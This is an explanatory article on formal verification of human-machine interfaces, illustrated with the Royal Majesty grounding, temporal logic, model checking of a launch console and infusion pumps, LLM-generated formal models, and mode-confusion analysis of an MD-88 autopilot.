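# Formal verification of human-machine interfaces for increasingly autonomous systems

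## Why interfaces to autonomous systems are checked with mathematics

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to show that a model of a system has a stated property. It has worked particularly well for computer hardware. Researchers also apply it to human-machine interfaces, the displays and controls through which an operator and a machine exchange information and commands. The operator is the person who supervises or controls the machine, such as a pilot, a ship's officer or a nurse with an infusion pump. Researchers hope to find, during design, the combinations of machine behaviour and human action that could lead to an accident. Because engineers cannot build an operator to a specification, as they can a circuit, a proof about how operator and machine will behave together rests on assumptions about the operator.

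### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from where it grounded. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

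The first failure came about 52 minutes after departure, when the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver worked loose. The cruise line had configured the receiver to switch to dead reckoning whenever satellite data stopped, so it began estimating the ship's position from the last known position, speed and heading. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates, which did not account for wind and current, and for nearly a day and a half wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

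The receiver signaled the change with a one-second series of chirps and displayed the letters SOL (no valid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) in very small characters on a screen about three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, and the installer had connected nothing to its external alarm switch. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker, STN Atlas, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The map on the central console therefore looked the same as before, with the ship on its intended track.

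As a further safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed inputs, the two positions were practically identical, and the alarm stayed silent however far the ship drifted. Earlier reception faults had usually set off this alarm, so the officers had some reason to take its silence as a sign that reception was normal.

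The officers were, in the NTSB's words, "sailing the map display". All of them believed that the position on the console came from satellites. They plotted hourly fixes on a paper chart but took them from the same receiver. They knew what SOL and DR meant, but each testified that he had not seen the letters on this voyage. The chief officer found a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and took it for that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. On the next watch, lookouts reported red lights to the second officer, who took no action. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When a lookout later reported blue and white water dead ahead, he again took no action.

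Besides the interface, the board's statement of probable cause cites the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's poor training and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him. A second navigation receiver, which used land-based radio stations, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, but nobody had regularly compared the two receivers. Still, the board concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if its automation had suited the people who used it.

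### Modes, and the job of supervising them

A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it behaves and what its inputs and displays mean. Satellite positioning and dead reckoning were two modes of the ship's receiver. The NTSB cites a clearer example from aviation. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountainside on its approach to Strasbourg, and French investigators found that the pilots had confused two modes of one control. The pilots had meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the displays for the two modes were almost identical.

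Both accidents involved mode confusion, in which the operator's belief about the machine's current mode differs from its actual mode. This may lead to an automation surprise, in which the machine does something the operator did not expect. In their 2013 review, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu trace mode confusion to interfaces that give too little feedback and to operators whose mental model, or understanding of how the machine behaves, is wrong. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, divides the problem into misidentifying the current mode, not understanding what the machine does in it, and having difficulty predicting what the machine will do. The officers of the Royal Majesty mainly had trouble identifying the current mode.

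Such errors matter more as machines take over more of the work, because the operator's job changes from controlling to supervising. Fixing a ship's position from landmarks requires an officer to look at them, but an officer supervising an autopilot has to notice a fault, usually after long periods without one. STN Atlas's own manual warned that a navigator who oversees a faultless system may lose interest in the task. Bolton and colleagues add that people may lack training for the new task, or may rely on the automation so heavily that they check other information less carefully, a tendency known as automation bias.

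The extent to which better design can help is disputed. The NTSB cites research for the unqualified claim that humans are poor monitors of automated systems. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, point out that the report usually cited for this view makes a narrower claim, that people are poor *passive* monitors. They want designers to separate the limits of human cognition from failings in the tools and tasks people are given. Checking the interface would achieve little if poor monitoring came entirely from human limits, but the small letters in the chart room suggest that it comes at least partly from the tools.

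Aviation researchers Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, use "increasingly autonomous system" for a system with more autonomous functions than those in use today, so which systems qualify will change over time. Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, expect such systems to bring many unfamiliar divisions of labour between people and machines. As a result, according to Neogi and colleagues, one party may have the authority to act while another bears responsibility for the outcome. Suppose an aircraft switches itself into an automatic hover below a certain speed. The pilot did not command the hover but is still responsible for it, so the automation creates extra work for the pilot, who must watch the displays to see whether the hover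 has begun.

Aviation relies on pilots to handle problems that no procedure covers, so removing them to eliminate the interface problem would also remove a safeguard. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. The pilots had to improvise, which they can only do if the interface shows them what the machine is doing.

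### A light with two switches

A formal check starts from a model precise enough for a computer to explore. Bolton and colleagues illustrate this with a light that has two switches, like the light on a staircase. Each switch is either up or down, and the operator can flip either one. The light is on when exactly one switch is up and off otherwise.

This is a state machine, which is a set of states and the rules for moving between them. The two switches have two positions each and the light has two conditions, which makes eight combinations, but only four can occur if the light responds at once.

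| State | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Light | After flipping switch 1 | After flipping switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | down | down | off | s1 | s2 |
| s1 | up | down | on | s0 | s3 |
| s2 | down | up | on | s3 | s0 |
| s3 | up | up | off | s2 | s1 |

Now take somebody who stands at switch 1, does not know about switch 2, and believes that the light is on whenever switch 1 is up. Written as a property, the belief is "always, if switch 1 is up, the light is on". To check it, a program starts from s0, follows every possible flip, and tests the property in each state it reaches. In s1 the property holds. In s3 it fails, and the program returns the run that led there, which is called a counterexample:

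| Step | What happens | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | down | down | off |
| 1 | operator flips switch 1 | up | down | on |
| 2 | operator flips switch 2 | up | up | off |

A counterexample is useful because it gives the designer a sequence of events to follow. In this one, the light goes out although nobody has touched the only switch the first person knows about, which is a small automation surprise. The remedy might be to tell people about the second switch or to rewire the light, but the program does not determine which is better.

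### Saying "always" and "eventually" precisely

The word "always" in that property belongs to temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes from step to step. In the table below, p and q stand for any plain statement about a state, such as "the light is on".

| Symbol | Name | Plain reading | Example with the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p is true now and at every later step | the light never goes out |
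| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later step | the light comes on sooner or later |
| X p | next | p is true at the next step | one step from now the light is on |
| p U q | until | q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that | both switches stay down until the light comes on |
| Y p, or prev | previously | p was true one step ago | a moment ago the light was off |
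| p S q | since | q was true at some point, and p has been true ever since | the light has stayed on since somebody flipped a switch |
| A | on all paths | whatever happens from here | no sequence of flips can prevent it |
| E | on some path | in at least one possible future | some sequence of flips brings it about |

The last two combine with the others. AG p means that p is true in every state the system can ever reach, and EF p means that some possible future leads to p. The formula

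AG (light off → EF light on)

therefore reads: in every reachable state, if the light is off, there is some way to turn it on. This is true of the model, since one flip is enough from either s0 or s3.

Replacing "some way" with "all ways" changes the answer. AF (light on) means that, from the start, every possible run eventually reaches a state where the light is on. If the model lets the operator do nothing, this is false, and the counterexample is a run that stays in s0 forever. It becomes true once the modeller adds the statement "the operator sooner or later flips a switch". A statement about what the operator will do, on which the proof depends, is an operator assumption. This one is harmless for a staircase light, but assuming that a pilot will answer a warning requires evidence from observing real people.

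### Searching every state, or arguing about all of them

The procedure applied to the light is called model checking. The analyst supplies a model and a property, and a program automatically searches every possible state of the model to see whether the property always holds. The program either confirms that it does or returns a counterexample.

Theorem proving is closer to a pencil-and-paper proof. The analyst builds an argument from axioms, and a program called a proof assistant checks the steps and fills in routine ones. Suppose the light in the earlier example has any number of switches, wired so that every flip changes the light, and u is the number of switches that are up. The claim is that the light is on exactly when u is odd. At the start, u is 0 and the light is off, so the claim is true. Each flip changes u by one, which switches it between odd and even, and also changes the light.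 So if the claim was true before a flip, it is still true afterward. This proof covers any number of switches, whereas a model checker would need a separate search for each number.

Theorem proving requires a person to devise the argument. Bolton and colleagues judged in 2013 that it took considerable effort from highly trained experts, and that a computer could do less of the work when the logic was richer. They also thought it less likely than model checking to reveal behaviour the analyst had not anticipated, because the analyst steers the proof. For interfaces, this limitation probably matters more than the effort, because the worry is about combinations that nobody thought of.

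### What exhaustive search adds, and where it stops

User tests and simulations examine the situations that somebody has arranged. A user test shows what people actually do better than a formal check does, and a simulation can handle far larger and more realistic systems. But neither is exhaustive, and Bolton and colleagues argue that a dangerous interaction can lie in a combination of conditions that no test included. On the Royal Majesty, the navigation system had performed reliably for three and a half years, and watching officers use it with a working antenna would have revealed very little. A model checker given the property "always, if the receiver is dead reckoning, the central console shows it" would have returned a two-step counterexample in which the cable comes loose and the mode changes but the console stays the same, provided that the model included the fallback.

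Other systematic methods besides formal verification can find such a fault. The NTSB thought that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through how each part can fail and what would follow, would probably have exposed the ship's problems. Some counterexamples found by formal verification also don't describe a real danger, and Bolton and colleagues stress that a usability expert still has to judge whether each violation would trouble anybody.

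Two limits apply to the method in every application. The first is state explosion. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, so ten switches give 1,024 states and forty give about a trillion. A cockpit has many more than forty things that can vary, and a model of the pilot's own tasks adds others. Model checkers can store large sets of states in compact form, skip states that are mirror images of one another (s1 and s2 above, for a property that treats both switches alike), or work on a simplified model that leaves out detail irrelevant to the property. These techniques make larger systems checkable, but state explosion still limits their size. The second limit concerns continuous quantities such as speed and position. According to Bolton and colleagues, the techniques available in 2013 could handle about half a dozen of them at most. Modellers often replace a position with a cruder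 description, such as "on track" or "off track".

The other limit is that a proof applies to the model, not to the real system. An invalid model can show problems that the real system doesn't have, or hide ones that it does. The Royal Majesty illustrates how a model could hide a problem. During construction, STN Atlas learned that a land-based radio system would back up the GPS receiver, but nobody told the company that the receiver would fall back on dead reckoning. Its designers did not expect a device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send anything other than satellite positions. A formal model based on what they knew would very likely have had no dead-reckoning mode in the receiver. The property about the console would then have passed because the situation it describes could never arise in the model. This is called a vacuous proof, and more computing power does not prevent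 it.

Models of people are at least as easy to get wrong as models of receivers. In the assured-interface approach, designers deal with this by writing down what they expect of the pilot and what they require of an autonomous co-pilot, then proving that the two together are safe if both behave as written. A separate check tests whether the co-pilot's program meets its requirements. Collins Aerospace, Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technology developed the approach from 2021 to 2023 in the NASA-funded project AHMIIAS ("Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems"). *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a co-pilot that learns the pilot's preferences.

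## Modelling an interface and stating what it must do

A model of a real interface is a state machine, like the light with two switches, but the modeller first has to find out the device's states and rules. The sources the modeller uses determine which faults a check can find.

| Source of the model | What the model describes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating manual | the interface as the maker explains it to operators | behaviour that the manual omits or gets wrong |
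| Source code | what the software does | what the designers intended, and hardware problems such as a screen in the wrong room |
| Prototype | a design, or an outsider's reconstruction of a device | any difference between the prototype and the product |
| Written procedure | the steps people should follow | what the device does when somebody departs from the steps |
| Experiments on the running system | the behaviour that the experiments triggered | rare states that nobody triggered |

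Source code is probably the most faithful of these when researchers can get it. Jean (2025), in *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada*, describes earlier work in which researchers derived a model from infusion pump code and found design problems in several manufacturers' products, even though the researchers had only part of the software. When manufacturers keep their code secret, as many do, a program can try inputs on the running system and build a model from the responses. This is called active automata learning. *Formal Methods Meet AI Guidance for Correct Software Development* (2026) demonstrates a model learned this way on a real web application.

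### A launch console, from its manual

In *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues (2015) worked from the system's operations manual. The Brazilian space programme had used the system for more than 15 years to test and prepare satellite launch rockets. It was due for replacement, and the team wanted a reference model that the programme could use to check the new interface.

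The system has six workstations, and the published model covers the one that monitors the sequence of flight events. Its screen has 23 panels, and a row of buttons switches between them. A reading that goes out of bounds turns yellow for an alert or red for an alarm, and it may blink. The button for that reading's panel changes in the same way, so an operator looking at another panel still gets a signal.

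The team wrote the model in the language of IVY, a tool that translates interface models into input for the model checker NuSMV. They modelled each panel as a component with attributes (such as the colour of a reading), actions (such as pressing a button) and rules. One rule is that pressing the Synoptic button brings up the Synoptic panel. Another is that the button works only on panels with the row of buttons, which excludes the login and exit panels. The team left the rocket out of the model and let the readings take any value at any time, so the search covered every combination of faults in the modelled readings without anyone having to list them.

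The model included four panels in detail and four readings. It had 490 lines, 168 rules and about eight million reachable states, and NuSMV could check the published properties in under five minutes. A master's student with some training in formal methods and none in interface design built this model and one of a second workstation in six months.

To test the model, the team used NuSMV to check a claim they expected to be false, that a normal reading can never turn red at the next step. NuSMV returned a counterexample, but in it the reading was red during an acknowledged *alert*, which did not fit their understanding of the manual. They traced the problem to alerts on non-critical readings, which the manual described inaccurately. If such an alert can occur, the operator could encounter undocumented behaviour. The team discussed this with the system's operator and added the case to the model.

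This was a fault in the manual, and the console itself may have worked properly. Campos and colleagues argue that it still matters, because operators of such systems follow procedures and rarely explore beyond them, so they don't learn what the manual leaves out. The reverse error is harder to catch, because a model built from the manual will pass even if the real console breaks a rule the manual gives.

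The rules of a model can also contradict each other, for example by giving the same action incompatible effects. The model may then allow no behaviour at all, in which case every "always" property passes vacuously. The team checked for this by testing the opposites of some properties that had passed. An opposite should fail in a sound model, but it passes along with the original property in a contradictory one.

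### A syringe driver, rebuilt from training guides

Jean's own study, a master's dissertation at Swansea University, concerns the T34, a portable battery-powered pump that delivers a syringe of medicine under the skin over 24 hours, often in palliative care. Because the maker's specifications are proprietary, Jean reconstructed the device from National Health Service training guidance and published general safety requirements for infusion pumps. The model is a state machine of screens and keys. For example, when the screen shows "Start Infusion?", pressing Yes leads to "Pump Delivering", while two minutes without a response leads to an alert that the pump has paused too long.

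Jean then wrote a working prototype in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that comes with a prover. The programmer can give each procedure a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. The prover tries to show that no run can break them. This automates much of the work of theorem proving, though Jean still spent considerable time finding conditions the prover could use.

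One function divides the volume in the syringe by 24 to get the hourly flow rate. The prover reported a possible division by zero, so Jean added a precondition that the volume is above zero and a postcondition that the rate is above zero and at most 5 millilitres per hour. The prover then confirmed that the calculation could not overflow or divide by zero.

SPARK users grade such results on five levels: Stone, Bronze, Silver, Gold and Platinum. Jean's three main packages, for the syringe, the display and the control system, all reached Silver, so they will not fail with a run-time error such as a number too large to store. Gold would also require proof that the program meets its stated conditions, including the limit on the flow rate. For Gold, the display package would have needed a proof that every message fits within 15 characters, so that the small screen never cuts one off. Jean also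 left the graphics library out of the verification, so the proofs do not cover the code that draws the screen.

The study did find a problem in the real T34's interface. After a nurse inserts a syringe, the screen shows "Check Syringe" on one line and "Loaded Correctly" on the next. The pump has already recognised the syringe, but an inexperienced nurse may take the top line as an instruction and insert it again, which delays treatment. Jean found this by manually checking the design against a requirement that the display be concise and clear. The prover played no part in this, and probably could not have, because a postcondition can specify which words appear on a screen but not how a nurse will understand them.

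### Models written by language models

Building the console model took a trained student months. *SpecMAS* (Agrawal, Ranade and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of language-model agents to build models instead. The agents start from a standard operating procedure, which sets out how people should run a system. They identify the system's modes, variables and transitions, and write a NuSMV model. A reasoning agent extracts properties from the same document, including implied ones. If NuSMV finds that a property fails, a debugging agent uses the counterexample to correct the model, and this repeats until every property passes.

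Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated the system on a set of case studies and proposed a benchmark for comparing others with it. They describe the outcome as "provable correctness by construction", which is reasonable if engineers then build the system from the model, but does not apply to a device that already exists. Suppose the agents had modelled the bridge of the Royal Majesty and checked whether the console always shows when the receiver is dead reckoning. The property would have failed, and the debugging agent might have repaired the model by adding a warning to the modelled console. Every property would then have passed, but the real console would have been unchanged. Taking the model and the properties from one document is a further weakness, because an agent that misreads the document may make the same mistake in both, and the model will then satisfy the properties despite the mistake.

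A person or a tool therefore has to check the model against the device. *Specula* (2026) automates this check for software whose code is available. Its agents write a model in the specification language TLA+ and revise it until it conforms to the code and until the bugs that the model checker finds also occur when the code runs. *PAT-Agent*, by Zuo and colleagues, deals with the shared-document problem by checking the model against requirements that the user specifies. It outperformed the methods it was compared with on 40 systems, but its repair loop still edits the model. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) covers only the properties. Its pipeline extracts requirements from ordinary text, discards those that cannot be verified on the system model, and translates the rest into queries for a model checker. It would presumably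 discard Jean's requirement for a clear display.

Tests of how well generated models match real systems have given poor results so far. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, from the operating-systems research group SIGOPS, reports that leading language models score near-perfectly on syntax but average around 46% on conformance to the real system and 41% on the properties the system should satisfy. *Evaluating Natural-Language-to-TLA+ Generation* reports that at best 8.6% of TLA+ models written from plain-language descriptions were correct in meaning, though 25 of the 30 language models tested were open-weight. Newer language models may well do better.

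SIGOPS describes two typical mismatches between generated models and real systems. Some models enter states that the real system never reaches. In interface verification, these models produce false alarms, which take up an analyst's time but are recognised as false when somebody tries to reproduce them. Other models never reach states that the real system always reaches, so properties about those states pass vacuously, and no counterexample prompts anyone to investigate.

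*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 papers and finds the same pattern of good syntax and unreliable meaning, which is why so many of the systems include a human check. In one of them, by Jha and colleagues, the language model produces code, a NuSMV model and an explicit map between the two, so that a person can check the correspondence item by item. The console team could question a specialist from the space institute, and one member compared the finished model with the manual. For a pump whose code is secret, the equivalent check would be to press the same keys on the pump and in the model and compare the results.

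### Four families of property

Once there is a model, the analyst has to state which properties it should satisfy. José Creissac Campos and Michael Harrison sorted interface properties into four families, which Bolton and colleagues describe in their review. Reachability concerns whether the interface can get to a given state. Visibility concerns whether an action produces feedback the operator can see. Task-related properties concern whether the operator can achieve a particular goal. Reliability covers other features that make the interaction safe, such as a key that always has the same effect.

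The table gives an example of each for a pump. "Just pressed" means that the key press led to the current state.

| Family | Example formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | AG (state = X → EF state = Y) | whenever the interface is in state X, there is some way to reach state Y |
| Visibility | AG (start just pressed → AF message shown) | after the operator presses start, a message appears sooner or later, whatever else happens |
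| Task-related | AG (alarm sounding → EF alarm acknowledged) | whenever an alarm sounds, the operator has some way to acknowledge it |
| Reliability | AG (stop just pressed → not infusing) | whenever the operator presses stop, the pump stops |

These formulas are weak requirements. EF requires only that some route exists, which could take forty key presses that no nurse would discover. AF sets no time limit, so a message that appears an hour later satisfies the visibility example. The console team used a stricter version with AX, which means "at the next step, whatever happens".

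Small differences in wording also change what a check establishes. The console team first checked

AG (help just pressed → display = Help)

and it passed. It would be easy to conclude that help is always available, but the formula covers only what happens if the operator presses the button. On a panel with no help button that never happens, so the panel cannot violate the property. The team then checked, for each of the 23 panels,

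AG (display = this panel → EX (help just pressed and display = Help))

where EX means "in at least one possible next step". This failed for five panels: the lock panel, the panels of the login sequence and the logout panel.

The feedback check had a similar pitfall. The property required the button for a panel to change colour when one of the panel's readings went from normal to out of bounds. IVY turned this into three formulas, one for each colour the button might have beforehand. The formula for a green button passed, but the one for a yellow button failed, because another reading might already have turned the button yellow, so the new alert changed nothing. There is also a beep, but operators can turn it off.

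The property passed for a red button, even though a button that is already red should also hide a new alarm. It passed because the modelled panel had only one critical reading. The button could not be red while that reading was normal, so the situation in the formula never arose and the proof was vacuous. The team confirmed this by checking whether the model could ever reach such a state.

IVY offers templates for common patterns, so the analyst fills in the names of attributes and actions instead of writing each formula from scratch. Templates help less with properties that nobody thinks of. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study by Wu and Lee, who suggest that developers list properties themselves first and then ask a language model what they missed. This seems safer than having a language model write the system model, because a bad suggestion is easy to reject.

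### From every screen to every other

Campos and Harrison applied the reachability pattern to a medical syringe pump, on which the operator enters a prescription using a few buttons and a small screen. Their model of the interface had 54 states. For each pair of states X and Y they checked

AG (state = X → EF state = Y)

X can be any of 54 states and Y any of the other 53, which gives 54 × 53 = 2,862 formulas. Pairs in which X and Y are the same state are left out because their formulas are automatically true. All 2,862 formulas passed, so a nurse who reaches the wrong screen can always get back, and no screen becomes permanently unavailable.

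The same result needs far fewer formulas. The interface is always in one of its 54 states, so checking "if the state is X, there is a way to Y" for every X amounts to checking

AG (EF state = Y)

once for each Y, or 54 formulas in all. The longer list has the advantage that a failure identifies the starting screen as well as the unreachable one.

The proofs in this case are not vacuous. A formula about state X would pass vacuously if the interface could never enter X. But X is also the destination in 53 other formulas, and if X were unreachable, the one that starts from the pump's initial state would have failed.

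The result does not show how many key presses each route takes, or whether the screen gives any hint of which keys to press. It also does not cover what else happens on the way, so a route that passes through "infusion started" counts as much as any other.

### Conditions linked to mode confusion

Reachability concerns how operators navigate an interface. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineering researcher, and her colleagues listed design conditions associated with mode confusion. For five of these conditions, the table gives a formula that fails if the condition is present.

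| Condition | Example | Formula that should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect mode change | the Royal Majesty's receiver began dead reckoning when its cable came loose, without a command from anyone | AG (mode = M → AX (mode = M or operator has just acted)) |
| Unintended side effect | changing a pump's flow rate also changes its mode | AG (mode = M → AX (rate key just pressed → mode = M)) |
| Inconsistent behaviour | the up key raises the rate on one screen and scrolls a menu on another | AG (up key just pressed → rate higher than one step ago) |
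| Operator authority limit | a pump ignores the stop key while its keypad is locked | AG (stop just pressed → not infusing) |
| Missing feedback | the ship's console looked the same in both of the receiver's modes | AG (receiver dead reckoning → console shows it) |

In most of these checks, according to Bolton and colleagues, the analyst writes down what an operator would expect an action to do and then searches for a state in which the action does something else. To find missing feedback, the analyst also searches for pairs of interface states that an operator cannot tell apart because they display identical information, and for states in which the display misrepresents what the automation is doing.

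Joshi and colleagues applied the whole list to a simplified model of an aircraft's flight guidance system, using the model checker NuSMV and the theorem prover PVS, and showed how to identify every condition on it. But not every condition is a defect. An autopilot climbing to a chosen altitude is supposed to switch to holding that altitude when it arrives. This is an indirect mode change, so the formula in the first row would fail on every autopilot with the feature. Likewise, a keypad lock that prevents a patient from altering the dose is a deliberate authority limit. The analyst has to go through the failures and decide which changes an operator would be likely to miss.

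### A message that a key could replace

Campos and Harrison also used IVY to look for missing feedback in an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a vein. They identified three messages on the top line of the pump's screen that indicate delivery, and checked that one of them appears exactly when the pump is delivering:

AG (infusing ⇔ (top line = message 1 or top line = message 2 or top line = message 3))

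The double arrow means "if and only if", so the formula combines two requirements. If the pump is infusing, one of the three messages must be on the top line, and if one of them is there, the pump must be infusing. Violating the first requirement would mean the pump was infusing without the top line showing it, and violating the second would mean the screen was reporting medicine the patient wasn't getting.

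The formula failed. The important part of the counterexample is a single key press:

| What happens | Pump | Top line | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| infusion is under way | infusing | one of the three messages | holds |
| operator presses a function key | infusing | a different message | fails |

The pump kept infusing after the key press, but the message indicating this disappeared, so the first requirement failed. A nurse who walks up to the bed at that moment and relies on the top line could conclude that the pump has stopped.

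A user test might easily miss this, because someone would have to press that key during an infusion. They would then have to consider what a person who had just arrived could learn from the screen, since whoever pressed the key already knows that the pump is running.

### When a check fails, and when it passes

The formula refers only to the top line of the screen, so checking it can't establish whether the infusion pump's missing message would confuse a nurse. Another part of the screen might show that the pump is running, or the replacement message might disappear after a second or two. Bolton and colleagues point out that the models in this kind of analysis contain nothing about what the operator knows or expects, so a violation may not lead to mode confusion. Each violation therefore needs an expert's review or a test with users.

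In this review, operators and domain experts found both of the launch console failures described above acceptable. Operators explained that the yellow button was meant to draw attention to alerts in general, so it didn't matter that a second alert left the colour unchanged. Domain experts decided that the lack of help on the logout panel was sensible. Campos and colleagues accordingly allow that when a property fails, the design may be at fault, the circumstances of the failure may not matter for safety, or the property may not properly express what people wanted. The failures were still useful, because without them nobody would have asked the operators what the button was for.

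An interface can also pass a check and still have a real problem. On the Royal Majesty, the property "always, if the receiver is dead reckoning, the receiver's screen shows DR" was true, but the officers were looking at a different screen. The T34's "Check Syringe" message would likewise pass a check that it appears whenever the designers intended.

Designing an interface only to pass visibility checks could make it worse. The easiest way to satisfy "every fault produces a message" is to add messages, and Jean notes that some infusion pumps already show warnings so often that users come to ignore them. No formula in this section would fail on such a pump, because none refers to the operator reading the screen. To check whether the display is enough for the operator, an analyst has to add a model of what the operator believes the machine is doing.

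## Checking that the display lets the operator predict the machine

An operator's mental model can also be represented as a state machine, usually one much smaller than the machine it describes. An analyst can then run the two together through every possible sequence of events and look for points where they don't match. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani use four descriptions for this comparison: the machine, the distinctions the operator has to keep track of, the interface, and the mental model, which they take to be what the manuals and training teach. They treat the machine and the operator's task as fixed, and test the interface and the mental model.

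The method checks what information the operator gets and when, but not how it looks, so it would not have flagged the tiny letters in the Royal Majesty's chart room.

### A gearbox with eight states

Heymann and Degani's smallest example is the transmission of a vehicle with three speeds. The driver changes speed by pushing a lever up or pulling it down. Within each speed, the gearbox also shifts by itself between internal torque levels, which gives eight states in all. The transmission starts in state L1.

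| State | Speed | Automatic shifts | Lever up leads to | Lever down leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | low | to L2 | medium | – |
| L2 | low | to L1 or L3 | medium | – |
| L3 | low | to L2 | high | – |
| M1, M2 | medium | between M1 and M2 | high | low |
| H1, H2, H3 | high | between neighbouring levels | – | medium |

The driver has to know which speed the vehicle is in and which speed the next lever movement will bring, but doesn't need to track the torque levels for their own sake.

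The obvious interface shows only the speed, and the matching mental model has three states. This is too little information for the driver to predict what pushing the lever up will do when the speed is low, because it leads to medium from L1 and L2 but to high from L3.

A designer might therefore have the interface signal automatic shifts as well, and teach drivers that low has two parts. In LOW-1, where the vehicle starts, pushing the lever up leads to medium. An automatic up-shift moves the vehicle to LOW-2, where pushing the lever up leads to high. This sounds reasonable, but running it alongside the gearbox exposes a fault in two steps:

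| Event | Gearbox | Mental model | Same speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | L1 (low) | LOW-1 | yes |
| gearbox shifts up by itself | L2 (low) | LOW-2 | yes |
| driver pushes the lever up | M1 (medium) | HIGH | no |

Each row is a state of the combined system, made up of a gearbox state and a mental state. Heymann and Degani call the state in the last row an *error state* because the mental model gives the wrong speed.

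They also look for *blocking states*, in which the machine can make a change that the interface reveals but the operator's mental model does not include. Suppose the manual did not mention that a second automatic up-shift can follow the first. After one up-shift, the gearbox is in L2 and the driver's model is in LOW-2. The gearbox can then shift up to L3 and signal it, but the driver would not know what the signal means. Heymann and Degani's version avoids this by including the extra shift as an event that leaves the driver's model in LOW-2. An interface and mental model are correct for the task if the combined system can never reach an error state or a blocking state.

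### How an MD-88 lost its altitude capture

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) uses an existing model-checking tool, Murφ, to make the same kind of comparison for an aircraft autopilot. Its example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The autopilot's *pitch mode* determines how the aircraft climbs. In VERT SPD it climbs at a rate the pilot sets, in IAS it climbs at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed, and in ALT HLD it holds its current altitude. The pilot can also arm altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a chosen altitude. If capture is not armed, a climb in VERT SPD or IAS continues indefinitely. If it is armed, the autopilot switches itself to a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, as the aircraft nears the chosen altitude. ALT CAP levels the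 aircraft off smoothly. On entering ALT CAP, the autopilot also disarms capture, since the capture is already under way.

One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. The captain set the altitude, which armed capture, and began climbing in VERT SPD. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to IAS. Three seconds later the autopilot entered ALT CAP and disarmed capture, and a tenth of a second after that the captain turned the vertical speed wheel. This put the autopilot back into VERT SPD with capture no longer armed, so the climb continued. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." Capture had armed, but he had unknowingly cancelled the level-off by turning the wheel. The aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet, where there could have been another aircraft in real traffic.

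Rushby modelled the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture was armed. His pilot needed only one, the belief that capture is on or off. Pressing the capture button changes this belief, and so does reaching the chosen altitude, but getting *near* the altitude does not. The two models agree if the pilot believes capture is on exactly when the autopilot either has capture armed or is in ALT CAP. Murφ took 0.24 seconds to find a run that breaks this rule:

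| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot believes capture is on | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | VERT SPD | no | no | yes |
| pilot arms capture | VERT SPD | yes | yes | yes |
| aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | no | yes | yes |
| pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | no | yes | no |

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this problem by examining a specification by hand. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft is holding the altitude. When Rushby made this change, Murφ found another mismatch. If the pilot arms capture and then selects ALT HLD, the repaired autopilot disarms capture, but the pilot still expects it to work. Leveson and Palmer's own specification had the same flaw. They had not reported it, but they had warned that their repair might cause other problems.

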